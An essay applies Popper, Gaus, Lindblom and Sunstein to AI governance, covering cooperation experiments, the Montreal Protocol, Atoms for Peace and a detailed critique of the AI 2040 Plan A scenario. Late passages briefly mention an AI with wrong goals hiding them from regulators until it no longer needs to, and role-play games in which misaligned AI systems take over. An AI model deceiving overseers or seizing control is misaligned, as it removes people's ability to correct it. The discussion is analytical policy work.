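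Simmons's advice also requires people to know what the ideal society is. Carroll doubts they could agree on it, since philosophers disagree even about the assumptions behind an ideal, such as whether to suppose that everyone will obey the rules.

How much this matters depends on the number of peaks. If there is only one, reformers who keep going uphill will reach it, and Sen's method is enough. Carroll reports a calculation by the social scientist Scott Page for 14 options arranged in a line. Of the more than 87 billion possible rankings, only 8,192, or about one in ten million, have a single peak. The figure exaggerates the difficulty because it treats every ranking as equally likely, whereas similar societies will often be about equally just. But reformers can get stuck even if there is only one extra peak.

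### Down before up

The philosopher Gerald Gaus explained why a landscape of justice would have several peaks. Gaus (2018), *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, describes a society that has to organise public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each of the four to the market, to officials or to a democratic vote, which gives 81 possible societies. Gaus imagines a market socialist who scores them by justice, with the ideal at 100. The table shows some of these scores, with similar societies next to each other. The scores are invented.

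| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby reform | Officials | Market | Officials | Market | 60 |
| Today | Officials | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Further step | Vote | Market | Officials | Market | Unknown |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Putting public goods to a vote makes the society more like the ideal but less just, because incomes are still unequal and the rich can use their money to control the vote. Having officials set incomes makes the society more just immediately but less like the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice". Someone who always takes the nearby gain in justice is not using the ideal, so an ideal can guide people only if they sometimes accept a loss in justice to get closer to it.

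Whether a society should step towards the ideal depends on how likely it is to get there and how good the ideal really is. Suppose that a society that takes the step either reaches the ideal, which scores 100, with probability q, or gets stuck at 40. Its expected score is 40 + 60q, which is better than the nearby reform's 60 only if q is more than one third. If people have overrated the ideal and it is really worth 70, q must be more than two thirds. If it is worth 60 or less, the step is never worth taking.

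The gains and losses also fall on different people. Suppose the ideal is certain to score 100 but takes three generations to reach, and all three live at 40. Compared with the nearby reform, each of those generations loses 20 points, and each later generation gains 40. Once two generations have lived in the ideal, the total gain exceeds the total loss. Popper would reject adding these up, because some people would suffer for the benefit of others.

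The dilemma arises because institutions affect each other. If each of the four contributed to justice independently, the society could improve them one at a time and reach the ideal without becoming less just along the way. Gaus cites fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that changing a single rule can have very different results depending on the other rules in place.

Because institutions interact, a reform that fails alone may succeed as part of a package, which undermines Popper's advice to test one reform at a time. But interaction also makes distant societies very hard to predict, which is a problem for people who aim at a blueprint. Gaus asks how the market socialist can be so sure about the ideal society while knowing so little about the one just before it. He expects people to revise their ideal drastically as they approach it. Popper had already made the same point,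 that ideals change while people are trying to realize them.

*Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) summarises Gaus's view that people who think alike can imagine only a narrow range of societies, while a more diverse group can see more of them by pooling different points of view but will disagree about what to look for.

Giving each society a single score is also a large simplification. *On Sen on comparative justice* argues that if values are as plural as Sen suggests, justice is only one of them. Berlin would add that there may be no correct way to combine them into one score.

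### A million simulated reformers

*Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens, 2026) measured the trade-off with a computer model of 1,089 societies on a grid. Each society has a value, and similar societies are neighbours. Problem-solvers move to the best neighbouring society and stop when no neighbour is better than the society they are in. Ideal-seekers consider only the three neighbours closest to the ideal and move to the best of those. One version of the model keeps every society, and another removes between 3% and 39% of them at random to represent societies that could not exist in practice.

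| Result | Ideal-seekers | Problem-solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the ideal when every society is possible | 100% | 35% |
| Reach the ideal when some are impossible | 67% | 31% |
| Average final value of those who then miss it, where the ideal is 100% | 37% | 56% |
| Share of the journey spent below the starting value when some are impossible | 15% | 0% |

About two thirds of the problem-solvers got stuck somewhere worse than the ideal, which supports Simmons's warning. But ideal-seekers who failed ended up much worse off than problem-solvers who failed, and 6% of all ideal-seekers ended up in a worse society than the one they started in. When about a third of the societies were impossible, only 39% of ideal-seekers reached the ideal. In the version without obstacles, the two groups passed through societies of nearly the same average value, which surprised Hankins and colleagues.

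The model makes the task easier for ideal-seekers by assuming that they know exactly where the ideal is, that they all agree on it, and that it never moves. Popper and Gaus deny that real reformers are in that position. The model also contains no dictators who could silence critics. It makes the task easier for problem-solvers too, by assuming that they always know which neighbouring society is best. The results therefore can't show which strategy a real country should follow. Hankins and colleagues suggest making the reformers unsure where the ideal is, which would test Popper's objections more directly.

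## Must people agree on ends before they can cooperate?

The simulated reformers all shared the same ideal, but rival companies and governments do not, and they may still need common safety rules. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that people often act together without sharing ends, and that democratic government could hardly function if they didn't.

### Agreeing on the policy itself

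Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, imagined an official who must decide how to respond to inflation. The textbook method is to list every value at stake, from full employment to the safety of small savings, and work out how much of each is worth giving up for the others. The official then compares every possible policy, including the abolition of markets. Nobody has the time or knowledge to do this. A real official picks a simple goal, such as stable prices, compares a few policies that differ only a little from the present one, and expects to return to the problem later.

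Under the textbook method, a good policy is the best means to an agreed end. That test doesn't work when people disagree about the end. Lindblom's alternative, listed beside it in the University of Utah course notes *"Muddling Through"?*, is whether analysts agree on the policy itself, even if they disagree about what it is for. In his example, liberals and conservatives in Congress could vote for the same bill to extend old-age insurance, liberals to strengthen the welfare state and conservatives to weaken union demands for private pensions.

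Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, described a tax cut that one politician wants for its own sake and another wants only as a way to raise employment. If they must first agree on whether the cut is an end or a means, they may never vote for it. Lindblom thought that requiring this much agreement would also make a democracy less stable.

Lindblom's test shows whether a policy can win support, not whether it is wise. He admitted in 1961 that officials sometimes agree because they share a prejudice or have all missed the same issue. The result also depends on who takes part. The heads of the leading AI companies might all accept a rule that mainly keeps out newcomers, and Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of pacing have warned that government intervention could protect the profits of established firms. A policy that AI developers agree on therefore still has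 to pass the test among everyone else.

### The same rule for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named bargains of this kind in his paper *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. One judge may think a prison sentence is right because it deters crime and another because the offender deserves it, and both can sign the same judgment. When people in these disputes disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. The usual advice to people who are quarrelling is the reverse, to look for a higher goal they share.

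The idea predates its name, and Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with an early version of it, John Stuart Mill's remark that people who differ over the ultimate standard often agree on secondary ends. The lectures extend the idea from courts to democratic discussion in general.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguished two kinds of incompletely theorized agreement. People who write a constitution may agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", while disagreeing about what it covers, and their agreement comes under strain as soon as somebody has to apply it. People who live under the constitution may agree that a particular practice is right, but for different reasons. This kind of agreement lasts until a new case arises in which those reasons lead to different answers.

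Most positive visions of AI require people to agree on something abstract. So does the phrase "always under human control", which China used after the 2026 talks. A rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon would require agreement only on something specific, and two governments could keep it while wanting entirely different futures.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to a quarrel among people who work on AI policy. Some worried mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms, and others about far more capable systems in the future. Stix and Maas thought the two camps could cooperate on particular policies without settling the quarrel, provided that it looked hard to resolve soon and that the practical problem was urgent. They suggested several places to start:

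- Caution about publishing research. One camp fears that criminals will use the results, and the other fears that developers will one day release very advanced systems openly.
- Limits on AI that manipulates people. One camp objects to companies that steer their customers, and the other fears that a future generation could use such tools to fix its values in place permanently.
- Rules for military AI, on which activists from both camps had already worked together for years.

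Stix and Maas also looked at how earlier groups of experts had fared. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, whom they credit with laying the groundwork for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with Soviet colleagues. In nanotechnology, the chemist Richard Smalley and Eric Drexler, who later proposed Paretotopia, had a damaging public dispute in 2003. These are a few chosen examples, and the American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to avoid the expense of a race in missile defences. But the scientists and their Soviet colleagues could work towards the same limit without agreeing on whether liberal democracy or communism was better.

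### When the reasons come apart

Stix and Maas acknowledge that, under their proposal, a badly drafted agreement may cover only a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", when people need a certification scheme that names the tests. They add that an early agreement on one policy can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

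For AI, the most important weakness of such agreements is that they can break down easily. Suppose one group supports a cap on the largest training runs because it fears losing control of AI, and another because it fears job losses. If researchers found a convincing way to control advanced systems, the first group would lose its reason for the cap and the second would have to defend it alone. Because the groups had never discussed their reasons, they might not expect this.

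The same could happen to governments. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the level of risk at which a state prefers to pause depends on the capability gap between it and its rival. A pause that suits both sides may therefore stop suiting one of them after a breakthrough, even if that side's opinion of the danger hasn't changed.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, saying it now needed missile defences against smaller hostile states. It had accepted limits on such defences as part of a balance with the Soviet Union, which no longer existed.

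Agreement on ends would help when a rule stops working, because parties who share an aim have a reason to replace the rule, while parties who shared only the rule do not. On the other hand, most governments don't stick to an aim for as long as 30 years. An agreement on AI could also set dates for renegotiation, or require long notice before anyone leaves, in case its rules stop working.

### Ten players and 150 chips

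People who all want to avoid the same loss might be expected to avoid it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. The basic game had these rules:

- Each player had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for a common pot. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each.
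- Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each of the ten players.
- If the pot held fewer than 150 chips at the end, every player lost €15.
- Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Neither was binding.

In this assurance game, an equal share of the 150 chips is 15, which costs €6. If everyone buys 15, each player finishes with €32.50 (31 − 6 + 150 × 0.05). A player who buys none while the others buy 15 saves €6 but causes the loss, and finishes with €22.75. If nobody buys any, everyone finishes with €16, and no single player can prevent the loss, because nobody can buy more than 20 chips.

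In another version, the players didn't know how many chips they needed. After they had bought their chips, a computerised wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200. The group could still be completely safe by buying 200 chips, which would leave each player with €30. But a player who expected the others to do this could save €10 by not buying the ten expensive chips. The pot would fall to 190, so the player would receive €0.50 less from it and face a 10% chance of losing €15, an average loss of €1.50. That player would come out €8 ahead on average. Every player has the same temptation, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma, although nobody's aims have changed.

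Barrett and Dannenberg also varied the size of the loss, which in some games was a random amount between €10 and €20. Ten groups played each version.

| What the players knew | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the loss | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The threshold only | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The loss only | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
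| Neither | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When players knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Both failures happened because a single player bought far fewer than promised. When players didn't know the threshold, they proposed higher targets but bought about half as many chips as the other groups, and most broke their pledges. They told the experimenters that they had used their proposals to motivate the others. People hope a positive vision will motivate others in much the same way, but the proposals failed to do so in these groups.

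All 40 groups had the same goal of keeping their money, but this shared goal was enough for cooperation only when they also knew where the danger began. The experiment can't show whether a shared goal is necessary, because no group lacked one. It also gave players few means of coordinating, since they met once, communicated only in numbers, and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge.

Reducing uncertainty about the threshold helps only if the remaining range is very narrow. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg repeated the game with smaller ranges. No group avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but four out of ten groups avoided it when the threshold lay between 145 and 155.

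*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning partway through could help a group that didn't know at the start how much it needed to contribute. In the experiment, 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. Some groups knew they needed $120, and others knew only that they needed between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range was narrower. The table shows how many groups contributed at least $120.

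| What the group knew | Groups reaching $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 9 of 10 |
| $0–240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 4 of 10 |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning seems to have helped, though with so few groups the rise from three to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, or $22 from each member's starting $40.

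### Where the edge is

AI risk looks much more like the games with an unknown threshold. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system, or whether there is a single such level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can see the safety threshold. If these experiments are a guide, real firms that had to guess the threshold would find pacing harder than the firms in the model.

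Disagreement about how bad a disaster would be seems less of an obstacle, since the groups that were unsure only about the size of the loss did best. But even the smallest possible loss in that game was large enough to justify contributing, and someone who thinks AI can't cause a catastrophe expects no such loss.

Rivals may react more to each other than to the danger. In the race game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were just as reckless when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and they tended to be less careful when they fell behind. The experimenters had not planned to test these last two patterns, so they are weaker evidence than the first result. If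 these patterns hold up, seeing a rival act cautiously would do more for safety than a better description of the risk.

Governments can set their own threshold for AI, such as a maximum amount of computing power for a training run, even though they can't look up the natural one. Everyone would know where it was, but crossing it would not automatically cost anybody €15, so somebody would have to impose the penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this approach for problems whose natural threshold is unknown, and one of their examples is the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

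### A treaty about refrigerants

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. These chemicals cause skin cancer by destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, calls the treaty a spectacular success. By the time he wrote, 183 nations had ratified it and global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

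The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol promised a world much like the existing one, but with different refrigerants, rather than an ideal society. They also faced no sharp threshold, because the harm grew with the amount of CFCs in the air. The treaty is therefore good evidence that countries can cooperate closely without a positive vision or a known point of disaster.

Agreement on an evil doesn't by itself explain the Montreal Protocol's success, though Popper might have used the treaty as an example. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also targeted a specific evil, climate change, and did much worse. The US Senate opposed it by 95 votes to none, and many countries that ratified it missed their targets. Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to the costs and benefits of each treaty for the United States. By the estimates American officials used, cutting CFCs was worth the expense even if no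 other country did the same, while Kyoto looked like a net loss for the United States even if every country complied.

Several other things held the ozone treaty together:

- **Substitutes.** American companies led the search for replacement chemicals, which gave them something to sell when the old ones disappeared.
- **Payments.** In 1990 the richer countries agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra costs of poorer ones, which also had ten more years to comply. China and India joined only after that.
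- **Trade restrictions.** Members limited trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that this turned the problem into one where each country wants to join if the others do.
- **Monitoring.** Countries report their own production, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

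Some cuts would have happened without any treaty, because the United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 and other countries had also acted on their own. Those cuts would probably have been smaller and slower. Without the fund and the trade rules, poorer countries would have had good reason to keep building factories for the cheaper chemicals. The treaty had no positive vision behind it, so the result did not depend on one.

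AI is a harder case than CFCs in almost every way. CFCs were a small part of their makers' business, while frontier models are the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic. Tool AI might substitute for AGI, but only for customers who don't want what AGI would add. Air sampling can reveal secret CFC production, but not a secret training run. Still, a government convinced that uncontrolled AI would harm its own people might find some restraint worthwhile whatever its rivals did, as the United States did with CFCs.

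### Seventeen goals

The Sustainable Development Goals are the nearest thing the world has to an official positive vision. Every member of the United Nations adopted them in 2015. There are 17 goals and 169 targets, most with a deadline of 2030, on subjects ranging from hunger to the oceans.

In 2022 a team of 61 scholars published an assessment of the political effects of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, based on more than 3,000 studies. They looked for changes in how people talk, in laws and policies, and in institutions, and found mostly changes in how people talk. Governments and companies often refer to the goals, and 176 countries had presented voluntary progress reports at the UN. But the scholars found little sign that governments had moved money towards the goals or passed laws because of them. Governments tended to choose goals that matched what they already intended to do.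 Paraguay's national plan for 2030, for example, dates from 2014, the year before the UN adopted the goals.

The vision did have some uses. Campaigners quoted it to hold governments to their promises, and some cities went further than their national governments. But it also helped those who wanted to change nothing, including companies that described business as usual in the language of the goals.

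The Sustainable Development Goals mostly lack the arrangements that supported the ozone treaty. They are not legally binding, countries write their own reviews, and a government that ignores a target faces no penalty. Some poor countries receive aid that donors describe as serving the goals, but much of it would probably have come anyway. It is hard to establish what would have happened without the goals, because many of the reforms that governments credit to them were under way before 2015. The scholars' evidence suggests that most national policies would be much the same without them.

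This counts against the hope that agreement on a good future will produce action by itself. It is weaker evidence against positive visions themselves. The first two goals are to end poverty and hunger, so the list contains as many evils to end as ideals to pursue. A list of 169 dangers with no money or enforcement might have done no better. The assessment also covers only studies published by April 2021, when the goals were less than six years old, and people sometimes change how they talk before they change what they do.

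The goals were also easier to act on than a vision of AI would be. A country that teaches more of its children to read benefits whatever its neighbours do, and doesn't risk falling behind a rival. If governments did so little to pursue shared goals when doing so carried no strategic risk, they are unlikely to give up a lead in AI for a shared vision.

### Reactors in return for promises

Atoms for Peace combined a positive vision with a bargain. In 1946 the United States had proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. President Dwight Eisenhower tried something more modest in a speech to the UN in December 1953. He described a future in which the atom would provide electricity and help doctors and farmers, and proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for these purposes.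 Other countries could share the benefits if they kept to peaceful uses.

Eisenhower's vision was popular, and it gave governments that distrusted each other a reason to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency never became the large uranium bank he had described. Its lasting importance came from its inspections, which began on a small scale. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections and promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. It would have been much harder to persuade governments to accept inspections if the agreement had offered them nothing else.

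The offer also spread the means of making bombs. The United States published much formerly secret research, trained foreign scientists and exported research reactors. Canada agreed in the mid-1950s to supply India with a reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements included no right to inspect. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor, and described the test as peaceful. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tightened the conditions of sale.

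The benefits were offered in exchange for restraint, but they undermined it wherever inspection was missing. India had able physicists and an atomic energy programme before Eisenhower's speech, so it might well have built a bomb eventually without foreign help, though it would probably have taken longer. Political scientists still disagree about whether civilian nuclear aid generally makes weapons programmes more likely.

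The benefits of Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech are just as uncertain. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency deserve some of the credit. So do pressure on several governments to stop pursuing the bomb and American security guarantees, which gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for one. We can't know what would have happened without the speech. Some form of inspection would probably have come anyway, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, but fewer countries might have accepted it without the promised technology.

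Atoms for Peace did not slow the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The American stockpile grew from about a thousand warheads when Eisenhower spoke to about 18,000 by 1960. Some historians think the hopeful speech was partly meant to make that build-up easier for the public to accept. The bargain restrained countries that were far behind and had something to gain from the leaders. Most countries are in that position in AI today.

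Anyone making a similar offer on AI would have to decide what to share. A reactor produced plutonium as well as isotopes for hospitals, and whoever owned it had both. The benefits of AI are easier to separate from the technology, since a country can receive a drug that an AI system helped design without receiving the system. Sharing only the products would carry less of the danger that India's test exposed. But it would also leave the recipients dependent on whoever owns the models, and a government that remembers how quickly the nuclear suppliers changed their terms after 1974 may prefer to build its own.

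## Is AI 2040, a year-by-year plan, the kind of blueprint Popper warned against?

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes year by year how the United States and China could slow AI down together. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it, and the AI Futures Project published it in July 2026. It is 90 pages long by Timewell's count and has more than a dozen supplements. Few positive visions are nearly as detailed, so if Popper's objections to blueprints apply to any vision of AI, they should apply to this one.

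### After a forecast that ended badly

The project's previous scenario, AI 2027, was a forecast published in 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research while the United States races China, and the story ends either in human extinction or with a few people holding power permanently. Millions of people read it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that it was vivid enough to remind him of a thriller, and that Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read it. But it gave readers little to aim for, since even in the better ending humanity survives only through a desperate last-minute reset.

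In *AI 2040*, its announcement of the scenario, AI Futures Project recommends the plan as "the least bad plan we currently know of". It puts the chance that governments adopt the plan, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that even then the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. Together these estimates give a roughly 4–17% chance that such a plan is adopted and avoids total catastrophe.

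| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI is the main issue in the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and stop developing new models for about six months while they set up inspections |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise in step |
| 2033 | Americans begin to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year each |
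| Mid-2030s | Development pauses near the level of the best human experts, and AI systems at that level work on alignment |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
| 2040 | Governments give AI systems they trust the final say over a few critical matters, and superintelligence follows |

AI 2040 expects superintelligence in about 2030 without the deal. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as essentially an arms control agreement, an old and simple idea that AI 2040 tries to work out in practice. Only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can jointly control where new chips go. They also trace existing chips, and AI 2040 estimates that they would find about 98.5% of them. Each country then regulates its own companies and can inspect the other's data centres.

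Companies would also have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, except the weights. This would let outsiders check their work and companies in other countries catch up, so nobody gets far ahead. To discourage cheating, America and China would each build their new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a world war. In the scenario, America builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada.

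AI 2040 rejects a much longer delay mainly because the deal probably would not last. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A hidden project using the missing 1.5% of chips might also reach superintelligence after a decade or so, and better chips would make such projects easier to hide.

### A minimum for rivals to beat

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027 and small parts of the new scenario, argues in his introduction on Astral Codex Ten that governments can't sensibly regulate AI, or even react to it, unless they know what they are aiming for. Kokotajlo told him that the plan should serve as a "floor". When a politician proposes to ban data centres or retrain workers, voters should ask where that policy leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. They can use the plan this way without agreeing with it, as long as it makes them expect an answer.

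Alexander's first argument is very close to the Utopianism that Popper criticised. Popper would answer that a government can require safety tests without any idea of what 2040 should look like. Alexander's better argument is that AI will move too fast for governments to deal with problems as they arise. Like Drexler with his unofficial talks, he wants a worked-out alternative to exist before a crisis makes governments look for one.

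Most of the plan is also about avoiding evils, as Popper would have wished. AI 2040 lists five: misuse by terrorists and criminals, mass unemployment, a third world war, extreme concentration of power, and loss of control over AI. But most of these evils have not happened yet, and many of the plan's critics deny that the worst of them will.

### Ten years of trial and error

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, made nearly the same case against AI 2040 that Popper made against blueprints. He dislikes having one big plan drawn up in advance, thinks societies do better by trial and error, and says this plan leaves too little room for it. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that "the exact opposite" is true. It argues that a deal would give developers about ten years to find and fix their mistakes before AI takes over AI research, compared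 with the few months they might have without one.

The reply is right about much of the plan. The two governments raise the ceiling in steps, so they can see what each step did before taking the next. If researchers have not solved alignment by the late 2030s, the pause continues. The authors told Alexander that all their dates are provisional. Greenblatt thinks verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if governments ignored the rest, which would not be true of a design whose parts all depended on each other.

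Kokotajlo has also changed his mind in response to criticism, and now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation at home, followed by an invitation to China to do the same. He thinks a country already accepting the disadvantages of restraint would be more convincing in negotiations, and the benefits would not have to wait for a treaty. He also describes introducing inspections more gradually, with governments requiring monitoring equipment only in new data centres and waiting for these to replace the old ones. This would work like a building standard, and Popper could hardly have objected to that. Kokotajlo estimates that developing the first equipment would cost several billion dollars and that the requirement would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

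But trial and error requires people to notice the errors. Kokotajlo points out that a capable AI system with the wrong goals might hide those goals until it no longer needed to. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve an AI system that seems safe but isn't, probably in the first years of the deal, when they have the least experience. This is a serious problem for the plan, but a worse one for Krier's alternative, because regulators would have less time and outsiders would see less of the evidence.

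One commenter on the reply made a fairer version of Krier's point. Requiring AI companies to publish their research may well create more room to experiment later, but it is a very large change at the start, and someone could reasonably think it fixes too much in advance. The AI Futures Project answered elsewhere in the discussion that the plan could work with less transparency.

### What nobody could undo

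The scenario is very far from the reform of one institution at a time that Popper recommended. Most Americans lose their jobs and start living on a dividend within a few years, while robots rebuild much of the economy in special zones that foreign inspectors monitor. Kokotajlo expects existing political factions to collapse and new ones to replace them. If people were miserable in 2037, nobody could tell which of these changes was responsible.

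A possible defence of AI 2040 is that it predicts most of these changes rather than recommending them. Kokotajlo says that everything in the scenario is a prediction except the main recommendations, and he thinks AI will transform society faster without a deal. This is a good defence for the loss of jobs but a weaker one for the speed of growth, because governments in the scenario limit growth to one doubling of the economy a year. A government that took Popper's advice would probably choose a much lower limit, although slower growth would also leave less money to compensate people for lost wages.

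The predictions also require knowledge that Popper thought nobody had. According to Alexander, the dividend rises 64-fold in two years, from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, doubts the economic predictions even if the technology arrives on time, and so wonders about the policies built on them. Krier argues that the scenario barely distinguishes between a machine being able to do a task and a business replacing its workers. The scenario's writers have forecast AI progress well, but no one has a record of forecasting economies like this one.

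In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz also finds the growth figures too optimistic, but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. That seems right for the inspections, which depend on where chips are, not how much they earn. It is less clear that public support would survive, since voters who had lost their jobs might turn against the deal if the dividend was late or small.

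*AI 2040* tries to keep the deal reversible. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson warns that the world keeps building data centres while governments hold AI software back, so if the deal collapsed, a new race could go perhaps ten times faster. He compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. *AI 2040*'s solution is to destroy the data centres built since the deal, which would put both countries roughly back where they started.

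This could restore the military balance, but not the old society. By 2037 most Americans would be living on a dividend that governments fund by selling permits for computing power. Destroying the data centres would take away most of that income, and their old jobs would be gone. The prospect of such harm might deter cheating, as nuclear weapons deter war, but a reform that people can reverse only by ruining themselves is not reversible in Popper's sense.

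The plan does better on Popper's rule against sacrificing one generation for the next. AI 2040 predicts that people in the 2030s will become far richer and that many diseases will be cured. The main losers would be people who fell ill waiting for cures that a successful race would have brought sooner, but AI 2040 considers a successful race unlikely.

### Where America makes only good choices

Alexander says that in this scenario America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country behaves as it realistically would. This lets AI 2040 explore what good policy could achieve, but it hides the problem of getting a government to adopt it. One Astral Codex Ten reader called the premise so fantastic that smaller problems hardly mattered, and asked who could make such a deal, given that only Nixon could have opened relations with China.

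A reader of the project's announcement objected more specifically that the scenario's politicians have accepted by 2028 that AI and rivalry with China are one problem, although most real candidates see them as separate problems. The same reader asked why a president facing angry voters and a dangerous technology wouldn't take over the AI companies. Congress could not easily stop a determined president, and a takeover would be simpler to explain in a campaign than a treaty.

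AI 2040 expresses the hope that politics will improve in the 2030s because AI forecasters with a good record will tell voters which policies would work, and voters will believe them. These forecasters would supply the knowledge that Popper's planners lacked. But they would have earned their record in a world very different from the one they were advising, and by then somebody would have to check that their advice was honest.

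The project has tested its ideas in about 100 role-playing exercises. About ten started from a scenario in which American and Chinese leaders had informally agreed to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the others. They still went wrong when leaders changed. In roughly two games, governments limited computing power without seeing how companies used it, safety research made little progress, and a new American administration then abandoned the limits. AI systems with the wrong goals took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

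These are only games based on players' guesses, but they fit Popper's warning that a long project will outlast the people who believe in it. A deal that began in 2029 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and an American government that changed its mind could end it.

Popper also expected blueprints to require strong central rule. Krier fears governments would use the plan's inspections for repression, and the technology writer Ramez Naam calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" despite their good intentions. AI 2040 says that it proposes no global regulator, and that an American president can already seize control of an AI company's output or block its exports. Under the plan, the public would at least see the evidence behind such decisions. This openness would protect critics much better than Popper's planners did, at least in the United States, but Krier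 doubts China's government would let its citizens see what its regulators were doing.

The concentration of power is clearer between countries. Alexander describes every government except the two signatories as a "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observer that follows the rules in exchange for a share of the benefits. Most of humanity would live under this arrangement without a vote on it. Canadians, for example, might object to hosting Chinese data centres that America could bomb.

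China might not even sign. Alexander thinks China would welcome an "enforced tie" because it is losing the race, but Kokotajlo says the United States would keep its lead in computing power throughout. Some critics Mowshowitz quotes think China would accept equality but never a permanent second place, and that the United States would refuse anything less than first.

### Who controls the missiles

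The scenario's ending most resembles a blueprint. Around 2040, once experts are very confident that their AI systems are aligned, governments give an AI system what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Elected politicians and the Chinese leadership still make ordinary policy. If somebody attempted a coup and ordered a launch, the AI would refuse.

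Alexander's reason is that the remaining dangers, such as war or a broken treaty, would by then come from people, and a trustworthy machine that nobody can bribe or threaten would remove those dangers. He went further in a later essay, "Against Against Handover". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity".

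Teslo, who had just moved to San Francisco, was struck by how many people there regard this as one of the better outcomes. She asks how anyone could establish that such a system was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have agreed to let it rule. She finds it "difficult to see what democracy would mean in such a world". She considers AI 2040 the most concrete account of a handover, although what it describes for 2040 is much more limited than rule by the godlike AI in Alexander's essay.

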